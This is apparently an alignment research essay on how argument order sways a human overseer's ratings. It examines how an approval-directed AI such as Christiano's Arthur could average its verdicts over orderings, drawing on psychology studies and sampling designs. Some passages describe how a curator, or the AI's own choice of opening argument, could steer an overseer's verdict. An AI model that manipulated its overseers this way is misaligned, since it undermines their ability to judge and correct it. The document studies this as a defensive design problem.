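*Order effects in belief updating with consistent and inconsistent evidence* (1993) tested these predictions by comparing different groups of people and by comparing the same people's responses to different orders. When the evidence was inconsistent, later items influenced people's judgments more than earlier ones. This recency effect was larger when the conflicting items were further apart in value, as the model predicts. Training designed to help people understand the task did not eliminate it.

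### When the model predicts primacy

The simple rule always produces recency when the arguments conflict. The full model also allows for primacy, because people don't always adjust their rating after every item. *Adaptation to recent outcomes attenuates the lasting effect of initial experience*, a paper on risky decisions, lists the processes that matter: how people encode the evidence, whether they revise step by step or at the end, and how sensitive they are to each item.

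Hogarth and Einhorn expected primacy when people hear a few simple items and give one judgment at the end, because people form an impression from the first item and then make a single adjustment for everything else. If the items are complicated, people cannot easily hold them all in mind, so they revise as they go along even if nobody asks for a rating until the end, and this leads to recency. A long series makes primacy more likely, because people become tired or settled in their opinion and each new item moves them less.

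The night bus example illustrates this loss of sensitivity. Suppose the first argument has a strength of 0.6 but the second has a strength of only 0.2 because the overseer is tired. The overseer then ends at 0.64 after hearing the clinic first and at 0.36 after hearing the night workers first, so the first argument now has more influence. With a starting rating of 0.5, recency gives way to primacy when the strength of the second argument falls below 0.375. The average over the two orders is still 0.50.

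Christiano's Hugh gives one rating at the end of a few hours, and it is unclear whether to expect primacy or recency. The arguments are presumably complicated, which favours recency, but there may be a lot of them, which favours primacy. A designer would have to know which bias to expect before trying to correct Hugh's verdict for it.

Experience with a task does not seem to do much to prevent order effects. *Learning from examples does not prevent order effects in belief revision* (2010) reports three experiments in which people learned to classify planes as hostile or commercial from their route and identification, with feedback after each attempt. The order of these clues still affected their beliefs, in ways that generally fitted the model. In *Tax Professionals Belief Revision*, Pei, Reckers and Wyndelts studied how tax professionals revised their beliefs about ambiguous tax treatments.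 The order of the information affected experienced professionals, but the client's preferences did not. Inexperienced professionals showed the reverse pattern.

### Philosophers and the trolley problem

Moral philosophers should be about as well prepared as anyone to consider a moral question at length. In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012) gave pairs of hypothetical cases, in different orders, to professional philosophers, academics in other fields and non-academics. Some pairs came from the trolley problem. In Switch, a runaway boxcar will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a side-track, where it will kill one. In Push, the only way to save the five is to push a hiker with a heavy backpack in front of the boxcar. Other pairs contrasted a harmful action with a harmful omission, such as snatching a life preserver from a drowning person and failing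 to offer one. Still others described the same conduct with different luck, such as drunk driving that does or doesn't kill someone.

All three groups showed order effects of similar size. Among the philosophers, 73% rated the two trolley cases as morally equivalent if they saw the Push type first, compared with 54% if they saw Switch first. Order also affected which principles they later endorsed. The Doctrine of the Double Effect holds that it is worse to kill someone as a means of saving others than as a side effect, and many philosophers use it to explain why Push is worse than Switch. The doctrine was endorsed by 62% of the philosophers who had seen Switch first and 46% of those who had seen Push first.

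The participants may never have thought much about these cases, or may have answered too quickly. In *Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015) therefore designed a second study to give expertise and reflection a better chance of reducing the effect of order. They recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy, 94% of whom had a PhD, and 921 people with graduate degrees in other subjects. Each participant rated Switch and either Push or a variant called Drop, in which someone pulls a lever to drop a person in front of the boxcar. Ratings ran from 1 (extremely morally good) to 7 (extremely morally bad).

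| Case | Average rating when it came first | When it came second | Effect size (d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push | 5.5 | 5.2 | 0.18 |
| Drop | 4.8 | 4.3 | 0.31 |
| Switch | 3.2 | 4.2 | 0.62 |

The midpoint of the scale, 4, means neither good nor bad. On average, people who saw Switch first considered diverting the boxcar somewhat good, and people who saw it second considered it very slightly bad. If an AI acted on the average opinion of this sample, with 4 as the threshold, whoever chose the order could determine what the AI did. The average over both orders was 3.7, which is on the good side.

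The percentages show the same pattern. Among people who saw Switch first, 24% rated Push and Switch the same, compared with 45% of those who saw Push first. For Drop and Switch, the figures were 46% and 70%. These figures exclude the 2% of people who rated Switch as worse. As in the journalists experiment, each difference is only the minimum share of people whose answer depended on order.

Philosophers were about as susceptible to order effects as the other academics. One analysis showed a slight trend towards smaller effects among philosophers, but it was not statistically significant, and the study was large enough that it would probably have detected a modest difference. Specialists in ethics seemed, if anything, more susceptible. When Switch came first, 26% of them gave the two cases the same rating, compared with 56% when it came second. The figures for the other philosophers were 42%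 and 52%. This comparison included only 99 specialists, and Schwitzgebel and Cushman advise caution because they compared many subgroups.

They also asked half of the participants to reflect on each case by considering arguments on both sides and how they might respond to different versions of it. These participants had to wait at least 15 seconds after reading each case. Their median response time was 98 seconds for the first case and 66 for the second, about twice as long as in the other half of the sample. Reflection made them judge Push and Drop more harshly and made them less likely to give both of their cases the same rating (39%, compared with 54% of the other participants). But it did not detectably reduce the order effect.

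Order mattered outside the trolley problem too. The same participants considered a disease expected to kill 800 people, or a similar nuclear accident, and chose between a safe programme and a risky one. The options were worded in terms of either how many people would be saved or how many would die. Philosophers chose the risky programme 79% of the time when the wording was about deaths and 32% of the time when it was about people saved. When they then saw another problem with the opposite wording, their answers moved towards those people gave to the wording they had seen first.

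The effect of order on principles did not replicate. In 2015, 59% of philosophers endorsed the Doctrine of the Double Effect after seeing the Switch case first and 62% after seeing it second, a difference that chance could easily explain. The new questionnaire differed from the old one in several ways. Only 66 philosophers who were unfamiliar with this research took the version closest to the original, which is too few to rule out the earlier result.

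The evidence on expertise also covers only a few biases. *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* (Daily Nous, 2021) calls the question "anything but settled" because so few effects had been tested on moral philosophers. Its own study of philosophers and laypeople covered five biases, including question framing and the decoy effect, in which adding an option that few people choose makes another option look better.

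### Switch moves and Push stays

In the trolley results, ratings of Switch shifted by a full point on the scale depending on order, and ratings of Push by only 0.3. Neither primacy nor recency describes this pattern very well. If the first case always dominated, Switch would make Push look better by about as much as Push makes Switch look worse. As *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement* (2012) notes, many people see nothing wrong with flipping the switch when they consider that case. They are much less willing to flip it after condemning the push, but approving of the switch does little to make the push acceptable to them.

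One explanation is that Push arouses a strong emotion that carries over to the next case. Another is that Push draws attention to the way the action harms the one person, and people then notice the same harm in Switch. In *Order effects in moral judgment*, Wiegmann, Okan and Nagel (2012) argue that a complete account of how people make moral judgments requires investigating effects like these.

How the two items relate may also determine whether judgments of the second move towards the first or away from it. *Sequential information processing in persuasion* proposes that people interpret new information in line with their earlier inferences when the two have a lot in common, and in the opposite direction when they clearly conflict. Push and Switch have a lot in common, and their ratings do converge. Arguments for and against cutting the night buses may conflict enough to move judgments of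 the second away from the first instead. The paper says that researchers can't yet predict how large a discrepancy this takes.

For a curator, this means some verdicts are much easier to change than others. An overseer who firmly opposes pushing people in front of boxcars will probably still oppose it whatever the order of the arguments, so averaging will make little difference. An overseer's opinion of Switch is easier to influence, so the average could differ a lot from the verdict in either order. The spread of verdicts across orderings would help tell these cases apart.

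### Learning from the second case

The philosophers Zachary Horne and Jonathan Livengood criticised this research for measuring the wrong thing. They distinguish an updating effect, which researchers measure while people are still receiving information, from a genuine ordering effect, which researchers measure after people have received all of it. Someone who rates Switch after Push has considered two cases, while someone who rates Switch first has considered only one. The extra case may have taught the first person something, and if so, a different rating would not be irrational.

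Schwitzgebel replied that this is unlikely for experts, who know the trolley problem well and would learn little from a brief questionnaire to justify changing their minds. He also pointed out that the question about the Doctrine of the Double Effect came after both cases, so it measured a genuine ordering effect even by Horne and Livengood's definition.

An order-averaged verdict uses only ratings that the overseer gives after hearing every consideration. The large shift in ratings of Switch does not meet this condition, because participants were not asked to rate Switch again after seeing the other case. Endorsement of the Doctrine does meet it, but the order effect on endorsement appeared in 2012 and not in 2015. The trolley studies are therefore weaker evidence for order effects in an overseer's final verdict than the size of the shift suggests. Miller and Campbell's much older study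 is better evidence, because its readers gave an opinion only after seeing both sides of the lawsuit.

Horne and Livengood also argued that perception shows order effects, so nobody can dismiss every kind of judgment that order influences. Schwitzgebel agreed, but said that it depends on how large and how common the effects are. In the pairs of cases he and Cushman had tried, changing the order usually shifted opinion by 10 to 20 percentage points. (Order can also be a legitimate reason to judge differently, a possibility that bears on whether the overseer would want to average it away.)

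### From a minute to several hours

Even the participants in the reflection group spent less than two minutes on a typical case. If Hugh has three hours, he has about a hundred times as long, and he can do things the experiments didn't allow, such as going back to the first argument after hearing the second. People sometimes get over a first impression if they have long enough. LibreTexts gives the example of a couple married for thirty years, whose first impressions of each other no longer matter so much.

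Horne and Livengood doubted that seeing two cases in a particular order would have a lasting effect on a philosopher's beliefs, so they thought the order was unlikely to matter outside the laboratory. Schwitzgebel also doubted that the effect would last, but he didn't accept that it was therefore unlikely to matter. He thinks philosophers' opinions are unstable and may be pushed in different directions on different occasions. This would still be a problem for an AI that acts on a single rating, because the effect only has to last until Hugh gives his verdict.

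The philosopher Regina Rini found the results puzzling because experts should be able to remember their opinions. She suggests that Peter Singer would not work out a new answer if you asked him whether someone can consistently save a drowning child and ignore global poverty, because he has been writing about the question for over forty years. A philosopher with a settled view of the trolley problem should likewise give the same answer in either order. Rini suspected that the order effects came from people without settled views. In the 2015 study, 40% of the philosophers said that they had held a stable opinion on the trolley problem and the Doctrine of the Double Effect before taking part, but their order effects were no smaller. Rini replied that people may be reluctant to call their professional opinions unstable, so these answers may not identify the philosophers with settled views. If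 she is right, a designer can't find out whether Hugh's values depend on order just by asking him.

The belief-adjustment model gives one reason to doubt that more time would be enough. Suppose the night bus overseer goes back and forth between the two arguments, and each keeps its strength of 0.6. The rating never settles, but ends up alternating between about 0.71 after each reminder of the clinic and 0.29 after each reminder of the night workers. This gap is wider than after hearing each argument once. The verdict then depends on which argument the overseer considered last before time ran out.

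In practice, an argument probably has less effect the second time. If the strengths halve with each repetition, from 0.6 to 0.3 to 0.15, the rating does settle, at about 0.42 if each round begins with the clinic and 0.58 if each round begins with the night workers. Repetition reduces the gap from 0.36 to about 0.16, but a curator could still determine the decision. These calculations extend a model of short tasks well beyond the experiments that support it. To test whether real people behave this way, researchers could give two groups the same arguments in opposite orders, let both groups go back over them for several hours, and compare their final ratings.

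## Choosing which orderings to use

If Hugh spends three hours on each ordering, the 120 orderings of five considerations take him 360 hours, or nine working weeks. The 3,628,800 orderings of ten considerations would take him more than 1,200 years without a break. An AI that predicts his verdicts could work faster, but it would still have to predict the outcome of three hours of thought for every ordering. With more than a handful of considerations, a designer has to estimate the average from a selection of orderings, and the selection can change the result. (A real overseer would also remember the earlier runs, which is a separate problem.)

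### Random orderings

The simplest approach is to shuffle the arguments at random several times, get a verdict for each ordering, and average the verdicts. Much of the relevant theory comes from work on Shapley values, which the economist Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 as a way to divide a group's earnings among its members. If the members join one at a time, each can be credited with the increase in earnings when they join. That increase depends on who has already joined, so Shapley averaged it over every possible order. Researchers now use this method to work out how much each input contributes to a model's output. When there are many inputs, they can't go through every order, and the same is true of an overseer with many arguments.

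Hugh's final verdict may depend on the order of the arguments, unlike a group's total earnings, which are the same whatever order its members join in. But the basic results on sampling apply to any quantity that has a value for each ordering. *Climate-model factor separation with Shapley values and efficient sampling* (Jansma, 2026) sets them out for climate simulations. The average over M random orderings is unbiased, meaning that over many repetitions it would be neither too high nor too low on average. Its standard error, the typical size of its error, is about s/√M, where s is the standard deviation of the sampled verdicts, so halving the error takes four times as many orderings.

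Hoeffding's inequality gives a guarantee that holds however the verdicts vary. Let r be the distance between the lowest and highest possible verdicts. To come within ε of the true average with a probability of at least 1 − δ, it is enough to use M random orderings, where:

**M ≥ r² × ln(2/δ) ÷ (2ε²)**

Hugh's ratings run from 0 to 1, so r is 1. For a margin of 0.05 and 95% confidence, ε and δ are both 0.05, and the formula gives 3.689 ÷ 0.005, or 738 orderings. At three hours each, they would take a little over a year of full-time work.

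The number of considerations doesn't appear in the formula, so 738 orderings are enough for ten considerations or for a hundred. With six considerations there are only 720 orderings, so the designer might as well use them all. More actions do require more orderings if the designer wants all the averages to be within the margin at once. When Hugh rates ten actions, Jansma's version of the formula requires 1,199 orderings.

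The margin makes a much bigger difference. In the original night bus example, the average was 0.55 and the rating for leaving the buses alone was 0.5, so a margin of 0.05 is only just small enough. A margin of 0.01 would take 18,445 orderings. But if Hugh's verdicts never fell outside the range from 0.4 to 0.7, 67 orderings would be enough for a margin of 0.05. A designer won't usually know this range in advance, and Jansma suggests monitoring how much the sampled verdicts vary.

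### An ordering and its reverse

A designer can often get a better estimate from the same number of verdicts by pairing each random ordering with its reverse. If Hugh shows primacy, a consideration that comes first in one ordering gets too much weight there and too little in the reverse, where it comes last, so the errors tend to cancel.

Let σ² be the variance of the verdicts across all orderings, and let γ be the covariance between the verdict from an ordering and the verdict from its reverse. Jansma shows that the average over K such pairs has a variance of (σ² + γ)/(2K), compared with σ²/(2K) for 2K independent orderings. Pairing therefore helps only when γ is negative, meaning that an ordering with a high verdict tends to have a reverse with a low one. If the two verdicts always matched, half of the verdicts would add no information.

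Pairing works perfectly if the verdict depends only on which of each two considerations comes first. Researchers use a model like this in order-of-addition experiments, which look for the best sequence in which to add the components of a process. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling and designs for constrained order-of-addition experiments*, trace it to work by Van Nostrand in 1995. Leaving out random error, we can write it for Hugh's verdicts as:

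**V(p) = β₀ + Σ βᵢⱼ × Iᵢⱼ(p), summed over all pairs of considerations i and j**

Here Iᵢⱼ(p) is 1 if i comes before j in the ordering p, and −1 if it comes after. Reversing an ordering changes the sign of every Iᵢⱼ, so the terms in the sum cancel and the two verdicts average to exactly β₀. This is also the average over all orderings, because i comes before j in half of them. Two orderings would then be enough even for ten considerations. *Design of Order-of-Addition Experiments* (2018) lets the effect of one item preceding another fade as the distance between them grows. The terms still cancel, since reversing an ordering doesn't change the distances. Similarly, Mayer and Wüthrich (2025) prove in *Shapley Values* that a single ordering and its reverse give the exact Shapley values if no interaction involves more than two items.

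Pairing an ordering with its reverse can fail if the verdict depends on the arguments' absolute positions rather than their relative order. *Regression Models for Order-of-Addition Experiments* (2021) contrasts the pairwise model with one in which each component has a separate effect at each position. If Hugh's attention lapses in the middle of each session, he will undervalue B in both ABC and its reverse, CBA, so averaging the two verdicts won't reduce the error.

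In practice, pairing has worked well for Shapley values. *Sampling Permutations for Shapley Value Estimation* (Mitchell, Cooper and colleagues, 2021) compared five existing methods on machine learning models for six datasets, and pairing was the most accurate in every case. *Efficient Shapley Performance Attribution for Least-Squares Regression* (2023) found that pairing often made the estimates converge more than twice as fast, but helped little when the input variables nearly duplicated one another.

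Mitchell and colleagues also tried choosing each new ordering to be as unlike the earlier ones as possible. They scored each set of orderings by how unevenly it covers the possible orderings, and a lower score puts a tighter limit on the error. For ten items and 100 orderings, this method scored about 30% lower than pairing. The scores apply to any bounded function of orderings, including Hugh's ratings.

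### Latin squares and Williams designs

A Latin square balances the positions exactly, whereas random orderings balance them only approximately. For four considerations, this means four orderings in which each consideration takes each position once. The easiest way to make one is to rotate the list: 1234, 2341, 3412, 4123. But rotation keeps neighbours together, so consideration 2 comes immediately after 1 in three of these orderings and 3 never does. If hearing 1 changes how the overseer judges the next consideration (a form of carryover), rotation will exaggerate the effect on 2 and miss the effect on 3.

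The statistician E. J. Williams solved this problem for experiments that apply several treatments in succession to the same material, where each treatment may affect the result of the next. Williams (1949), in *Experimental Designs Balanced for the Estimation of Residual Effects of Treatments*, describes counterbalanced designs in which every treatment also follows every other one equally often. A design for n treatments takes n orderings if n is even and 2n if n is odd, so an overseer could cover either five or ten considerations in ten orderings. For four considerations, one such design is:

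**1243, 2314, 3421, 4132**

In the orderings 1243, 2314, 3421 and 4132, each consideration appears once in each place and comes immediately after each of the others once. The third ordering is the reverse of the first, and the fourth is the reverse of the second, so the design also cancels the pairwise effects in Van Nostrand's model.

To see what this balance achieves, suppose the overseer hears four considerations about cutting the night buses. Each changes the rating by a fixed amount:

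1. The clinic would treat people who now go without care (+0.12).
2. People who work nights would lose their way home (−0.08).
3. Most of the night buses run nearly empty (+0.08).
4. Some drivers would lose their jobs (−0.04).

The overseer starts at 0.43 and counts whatever comes first twice. The rating for leaving the buses alone is again 0.5.

| Ordering | What comes first | Rating |
|---|---|---|
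| 1243 | The clinic | 0.63 |
| 2314 | The night workers | 0.43 |
| 3421 | The empty buses | 0.59 |
| 4132 | The drivers | 0.47 |

These average 0.53, which is exactly the average over all 24 orderings, because each consideration comes first in a quarter of them. Four random orderings would typically miss that average by about 0.04. A single reverse pair does worse here, since the first and third orderings average 0.61 and the second and fourth average 0.45. The averaged verdict would favour the cut with one pair and oppose it with the other.

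The design recovers the true average in this example because the effects of position are additive. It can fail when an effect depends on three considerations appearing in a particular order. Suppose the overseer lowers their rating by 0.24 whenever they hear about the night workers before the clinic and the clinic before the empty buses, because they feel that someone is explaining the workers away. This sequence (2, 1, 3) occurs in 4 of the 24 orderings, so the true average falls by 0.04 to 0.49, and the AI should not cut the buses. But none of the four orderings in the design contains the sequence, so the design still gives 0.53 and the AI cuts them.

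No other set of four orderings in which each consideration comes first once would give the right answer either, because the sequence would have to occur in exactly one-sixth of them, which is impossible with four. Numbering the considerations differently produces six designs of the same kind. Two of these give an average of 0.53 and the other four give 0.47, so whoever numbers the considerations could determine what the AI does. The designer can prevent this by numbering them at random, which gives every ordering the same chance of appearing and makes the expected result the true 0.49. Averaging the results from several random numberings brings the estimate closer to 0.49, and the variation among those results shows how large the error is likely to be.

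*Experimental Designs Balanced for Pairs of Residual Effects* (1950) describes larger designs that balance more, with each treatment coming immediately after every pair of the others, in both orders. These designs take n(n − 1) orderings for n treatments, so four considerations require 12 of the 24 possible orderings.

### Rebuttals and other precedence constraints

All these methods assume that any ordering is acceptable. But a rebuttal makes little sense before the claim it answers, so a designer may want a precedence constraint, a rule that one consideration must come before another. Suppose A is the claim that people who work nights would have no way to get home, B is the rebuttal that the city would pay for taxis, and C is the argument about the clinic. If A must come before B and C can go anywhere, only ABC, ACB and CAB are left.

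The constraint rules out some of the methods above. The reverse of ABC is CBA, which puts the rebuttal, B, before A. A Latin square isn't possible either, because A can never come last and B can never come first.

It can also change the average considerably. The table applies the simple belief-adjustment rule with a starting rating of 0.5 and strengths of 0.6 for A and C and 0.5 for B.

| Ordering | Final rating | Does the rebuttal follow the claim? |
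|---|---|---|
| ABC | 0.84 | Yes |
| ACB | 0.84 | Yes |
| CAB | 0.66 | Yes |
| BAC | 0.72 | No |
| BCA | 0.36 | No |
| CBA | 0.36 | No |

The average is 0.63 over all six orderings but 0.78 over the three permitted ones. This overseer gives more weight to later arguments, and the constraint prevents the only argument against the cut from coming last. The constraint may still be right, since the rule assumes that the rebuttal has its full strength even when the overseer hears it first, which is doubtful. But with the constraint, averaging no longer treats the claim and the rebuttal alike, and a curator could exploit this.

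The permitted orderings alone can't show how large this effect is. Chen and colleagues explain that when one item always precedes another, the effect of that order can't be separated from the constant β₀. They faced such constraints in a survey at George Mason University, which had six questions in two groups. The group of two always came before the group of four, and within the second group, Question 5 had to follow Question 4 because it asked participants to recall a detail from an image in Question 4. These rules left 24 of the 720 possible orders, and the researchers randomly assigned one to each participant, with equal probability.

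When there are many considerations, it can be hard to count the orderings that respect a set of precedence constraints. Mathematicians call these orderings linear extensions. Graham Brightwell and Peter Winkler proved in 1991 that counting them is #P-complete, which means it is at least as hard as every problem in a large class of counting problems. Nobody knows an efficient exact method for any #P-complete problem. A designer can still sample the orderings without counting them.

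If there are only a few constraints, the designer can shuffle all the considerations and discard any ordering that breaks a constraint. Each permitted ordering is then equally likely to be chosen. For example, if five claims must each come before their rebuttals, 113,400 orderings of the ten considerations are permitted, or one in 32. Obtaining 738 of them takes about 24,000 shuffles, which a computer can do almost instantly, and the overseer hears only the permitted ones. If there are many constraints, too few shuffles satisfy them all. The designer can instead start from any permitted ordering, pick two adjacent considerations at random, swap them half of the time if the constraints allow it, and repeat. After enough steps, every permitted ordering is almost equally likely.

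A more obvious method gives the orderings the wrong weights. In this method, the designer builds each ordering from the start, choosing at random at every step among the considerations that the rules allow next. In the taxi example, the first choice is between A and C. Only CAB starts with C, so it comes up half of the time, while ABC and ACB each come up a quarter of the time. The average is then 0.75 instead of 0.78, a small difference here, but one the designer didn't intend.

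### Whether equal weights are neutral

If the designer wants to treat all the considerations alike, exchanging their labels should not change the weights on the orderings. Since exchanging labels can turn any ordering into any other, every ordering must have the same weight. Shapley relied on a similar condition, symmetry. As Mayer and Wüthrich state it, two players who add the same amount to every group must receive the same share.

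Giving every consideration the same chance of coming first can favour the side that has more of them. If there are three arguments for cutting the buses and one against, an argument for the cut comes first in three-quarters of the orderings. An overseer who gives extra weight to whatever comes first will then lean further towards the cut than they would on the merits alone. A designer could instead let each side go first in half of the orderings, but would then have to decide which side each consideration belongs to, and some don't clearly belong to either.

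Equal weights also favour orderings that few people would choose. Suppose five of the ten considerations are about transport and five are about health. Only 28,800 of the 3,628,800 orderings finish one subject before starting the other, so these get less than 1% of the total weight. In most of the others, the overseer moves back and forth between the subjects. Chen and colleagues note that questionnaires need a logical flow, for example with easy questions first to build people's confidence. They also prove that equal weights on the permitted orderings are optimal, by standard statistical criteria, for measuring order effects under their models, but this doesn't make equal weights the right way to define what someone would approve of.

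The alternative is to weight each ordering by how likely the person would be to follow it when looking into the question themselves. This fits Christiano's more conservative proposal, in which Hugh thinks for a few hours under completely normal conditions. A verdict Hugh would reach only after hearing the arguments in a bizarre order seems less like his own considered opinion than one he would reach through ordinary inquiry.

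The natural order isn't neutral either. What a person looks at first depends on what they already believe, what their friends are talking about, and which results a search engine puts at the top. Someone who already likes the clinic may begin with the arguments for it, and the weights would then count that preference a second time. Someone would also have to predict how the person would inquire, which would give the predictor some control over the weights. A reasonable compromise is to exclude orderings that would confuse the overseer, such as those that put a rebuttal before its claim, and to weight the rest equally.

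A designer can also check whether the choice of weights affects a particular decision. In the original night bus example, the overseer rates the cut at 0.7 if they hear about the clinic first and at 0.4 if they hear about the night workers first. The average exceeds 0.5, and the AI makes the cut, if the clinic-first ordering has more than a third of the weight. Equal weights give 0.55. If the overseer would naturally start with the clinic 80% of the time, natural weights give 0.64, so the AI makes the cut either way. If the overseer would naturally start with the night workers 80% of the time, natural weights give 0.46, so the AI makes the cut only under equal weights, and the designer has to decide which weights are right.

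## Getting many verdicts from one overseer

Each ordering the designer chooses needs its own verdict, but a person can hear the arguments for the first time only once. If the night bus overseer starts with the clinic and rates the cut at 0.7, they already know both arguments when the second run begins. Their next rating may therefore not be the 0.4 they would have given if they had started with the night workers.

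Ho and Min (2025) state the obstacle formally in *Causal Inference in Counterbalanced Within-Subjects Designs*. They define the response a person would give in the second part of an experiment "without any prior exposure" to the first part, and point out that researchers never observe this response when everyone goes through both parts. Psychologists call such an experiment a within-subjects, or within-person, design. In a between-person design, each participant goes through only one condition, so nothing carries over from another, but researchers never see how the same person responds to both.

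### Carryover between runs

A run is one pass through all the considerations in a given order, and carryover between runs is the effect of an earlier run on a later verdict. *Within-Subjects Designs* (Greenwald, 1976) describes how this can happen in experiments. People get better at a task with practice. They may also notice how the conditions differ, guess what the researcher is studying, and act on that guess. Or the first treatment may still be affecting them when the researcher measures the effect of the second. An overseer on a second run could easily show all of these effects, for example by noticing that only the order has changed and trying to be consistent.

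The usual remedy is counterbalancing, in which half the participants go through the conditions in one order and half in the other. Greenwald calls it "only partially adequate", because interference may run in only one direction. In his example, people take a reaction-time test after each of several drugs. If one drug is still active during the next test but another wears off in time, reversing the order for half the people doesn't cancel the error. The psychologist E. C. Poulton, who studied this kind of asymmetrical transfer, concluded in 1973 that researchers should ordinarily avoid within-person designs or check their results against a between-person design.

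The table shows what could happen to the night bus overseer. It assumes two identical overseers, one for each sequence of runs.

| Effect of the first run on the second verdict | Clinic-first run, then workers-first run | Workers-first run, then clinic-first run | Average of all four verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.70, 0.40 | 0.40, 0.70 | 0.55 |
| Pulls it 0.10 towards the first verdict | 0.70, 0.50 | 0.40, 0.60 | 0.55 |
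| Lowers it by 0.24, but only if the night workers came first | 0.70, 0.40 | 0.40, 0.46 | 0.49 |
| Raises it by 0.08 in both sequences | 0.70, 0.48 | 0.40, 0.78 | 0.59 |

In the second row, the carryover is equal and opposite, so it cancels. In the third, it runs one way, and the average falls below the 0.5 for leaving the buses alone, so the AI keeps them. A real overseer can go through only one of the two sequences, so even in the second row the average is 0.60 or 0.50 depending on which run comes first, and the AI makes the cut only if it is 0.60. A curator who can no longer choose the order of the arguments could therefore still choose the order of the runs.

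Anyone who borrows the method from experimenters could easily get the last row wrong, because experimenters usually want to know the difference between two conditions, and equal carryover cancels in a difference. In an average, carryover cancels only if it is equal and opposite. The textbook page *Carryover Effects (2 of 4)* gives an example of what it calls symmetric carryover. People score 8 in one condition and 5 in the other when each comes first, and 10 and 7 when each comes second. The difference is 3 points either way, but the average of all four scores is 7.5, one point higher than the average of the two first scores.

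Carryover is also hard to detect. Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Analyzing Within-Subject Experiments*, show that when researchers pool both halves of such an experiment, the estimated difference is off by half the gap between the two carryover effects. They took data from a real experiment that asked about support for spending on either "welfare" or "assistance to the poor", and subtracted 0.20 points from the second answers of everyone who had seen "welfare" first. By their formula, this changes the estimated effect of the wording from −0.28 to −0.18. The standard test for carryover did not detect the change with about 450 participants, and a designer with one overseer would have much less data. Liu and Zhang still endorse within-person experiments, because many published conclusions would survive a plausible amount of carryover, but they advise researchers to argue for their assumption about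 carryover on its merits instead of relying on the test.

### Waiting for the overseer to forget

The simplest way to reduce carryover is to leave time between the runs. Greenwald considers this the chief remedy, but it works only to the extent that the effects fade. Suppose the influence of the first run in the one-way example halves every month. Leaving three months between runs would then reduce the error in the average from 0.06 to less than 0.01. But ten orderings would take more than two years, and the city may need to decide about the buses sooner.

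While waiting, the overseer might also start using the night buses or read about another clinic, and their later verdicts would then be based on different information. A person can also forget an argument but keep the opinion it produced. In Miller and Campbell's experiment with the lawsuit transcript, how much people remembered did not account for the change in their opinions. A test of the overseer's memory therefore can't show that they are ready for another run.

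### Asking other people

A designer could instead use a between-person design, as survey researchers do, showing each ordering to a different person and averaging their verdicts. But then the group's approval would guide the AI, rather than the overseer's. If the overseer's average is 0.55 and the group's is 0.45, the AI keeps the buses even though the overseer would, on average, approve of the cut.

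A designer could use the group only to estimate the order effect. Suppose the overseer hears the clinic first and gives 0.7, and the group's ratings are 0.3 higher on average with the clinic first. Subtracting half of that difference gives 0.55, which happens to be correct. This keeps the overseer's own opinion of the buses. But it assumes that the overseer reacts to order as the group does, and people can react in opposite ways, as they did in Smith's survey about confidence in companies. For an overseer with recency who gives 0.4 with the clinic first and 0.7 with it last, the same correction would change 0.4 to 0.25, which is further from the right answer.

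### One random ordering

The overseer could instead hear the arguments once, in an order drawn at random with the weights q. With only one run, nothing carries over from an earlier one. The expected verdict is exactly the order-averaged verdict, because each ordering's verdict is weighted by its chance of being drawn. The curator can't choose the order, as long as somebody records the result of the draw and nobody can draw again.

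However, the AI acts on the one verdict it gets. In the night bus case this is 0.7 or 0.4, never 0.55, so chance decides whether people who work nights can get home. Over a thousand decisions like this one, the ratings would average about 0.55, but the AI would still make the wrong choice in about 500 of them. Choosing the ordering at random is harmless when every ordering leads to the same decision. An overseer who gives 0.7 under one ordering and 0.6 under the other approves of the cut either way, but the designer can't tell from a single verdict whether the overseer is like this.

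### Predicting the verdicts

Christiano's Arthur predicts Hugh's ratings, so Hugh doesn't need to sit through any runs. The designer only has to put the shuffle into the question. Instead of asking how Hugh would rate an action after a few hours, it could ask how he would rate it if a computer first put the arguments in a random order and Hugh then had a few hours to consider them. Let P be the ordering the computer draws, and let Vₐ(p) be Hugh's rating of action a after hearing ordering p. Arthur's expected rating for a is:

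**E[Vₐ(P)] = Σ q(p) × E[Vₐ(p)], summed over all orderings p**

The right-hand side is Arthur's best estimate of the order-averaged verdict. An agent that maximizes expected approval will therefore average over orderings without any new machinery, provided that it is set up to predict the overseer's verdict under a random ordering. That ordering must also be independent of anything Arthur does. Even if Arthur has already told the real Hugh about the clinic, Arthur must predict the verdict of a Hugh who has heard none of the arguments. Otherwise, Arthur's choice of opening argument would affect the prediction again.

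The designers can train such a predictor on real ratings, even though each rating comes from a single ordering. Suppose Hugh hears the arguments about each of several thousand proposals once, in a random order, and the designers train a model on his ratings without including the order in the data. If they penalize the square of each error, the best prediction is the mean, which is 0.55 for proposals like the night buses, where half of the ratings are 0.7 and half are 0.4. If they penalize the absolute error instead, any prediction from 0.4 to 0.7 does equally well for those proposals, and a slight majority of ratings at 0.7 would make 0.7 the best prediction. The orderings in the training data must also be random, because if a curator chose them, the model will weight each ordering by how often the curator chose it.

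This combination has the best features of the single random ordering without leaving the decision to chance, and it avoids the 738 three-hour runs that a margin of 0.05 could require. However, the designer now has to trust the model. Hugh can check at most one of the verdicts in the sum for any given decision, since he can come to the arguments fresh only once. Whoever controls the model can also influence every verdict in the sum, whereas a curator who chooses the order can only pick among verdicts that Hugh would really give.

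### How well models predict a particular person

Researchers have begun to build "digital twins" by giving a language model a lot of information about one person and asking it to answer new questions as that person would. *Twin-2K-500* (2025) collected answers to more than 500 questions from each of over 2,000 people. Across 17 tasks, the twins' accuracy averaged 72%. People don't always give the same answer twice, so it is fairer to compare this accuracy with how consistently people repeat their own earlier answers. The twins reached 88% of that consistency.

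These figures look better than they are, because much of what a person will say is predictable from the sort of person they are. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) reviews an earlier project that built agents from long interviews. On questions from the General Social Survey, an American survey, agents given an interview matched people's answers 0.83 times as well as people matched their own when asked again. Agents also given survey answers scored 0.86, and agents given only demographic details scored 0.74. On economic games, which ask people to make choices instead of reporting opinions, the figure was 0.66.

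*Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) found even less benefit from personal data. Twins given rich data about a person were not significantly more accurate than twins given only demographics, although their answers correlated somewhat better with the person's. The twins also differed from one another less than the real people did. Their mean answer differed significantly from the human mean on 105 of 164 outcomes.

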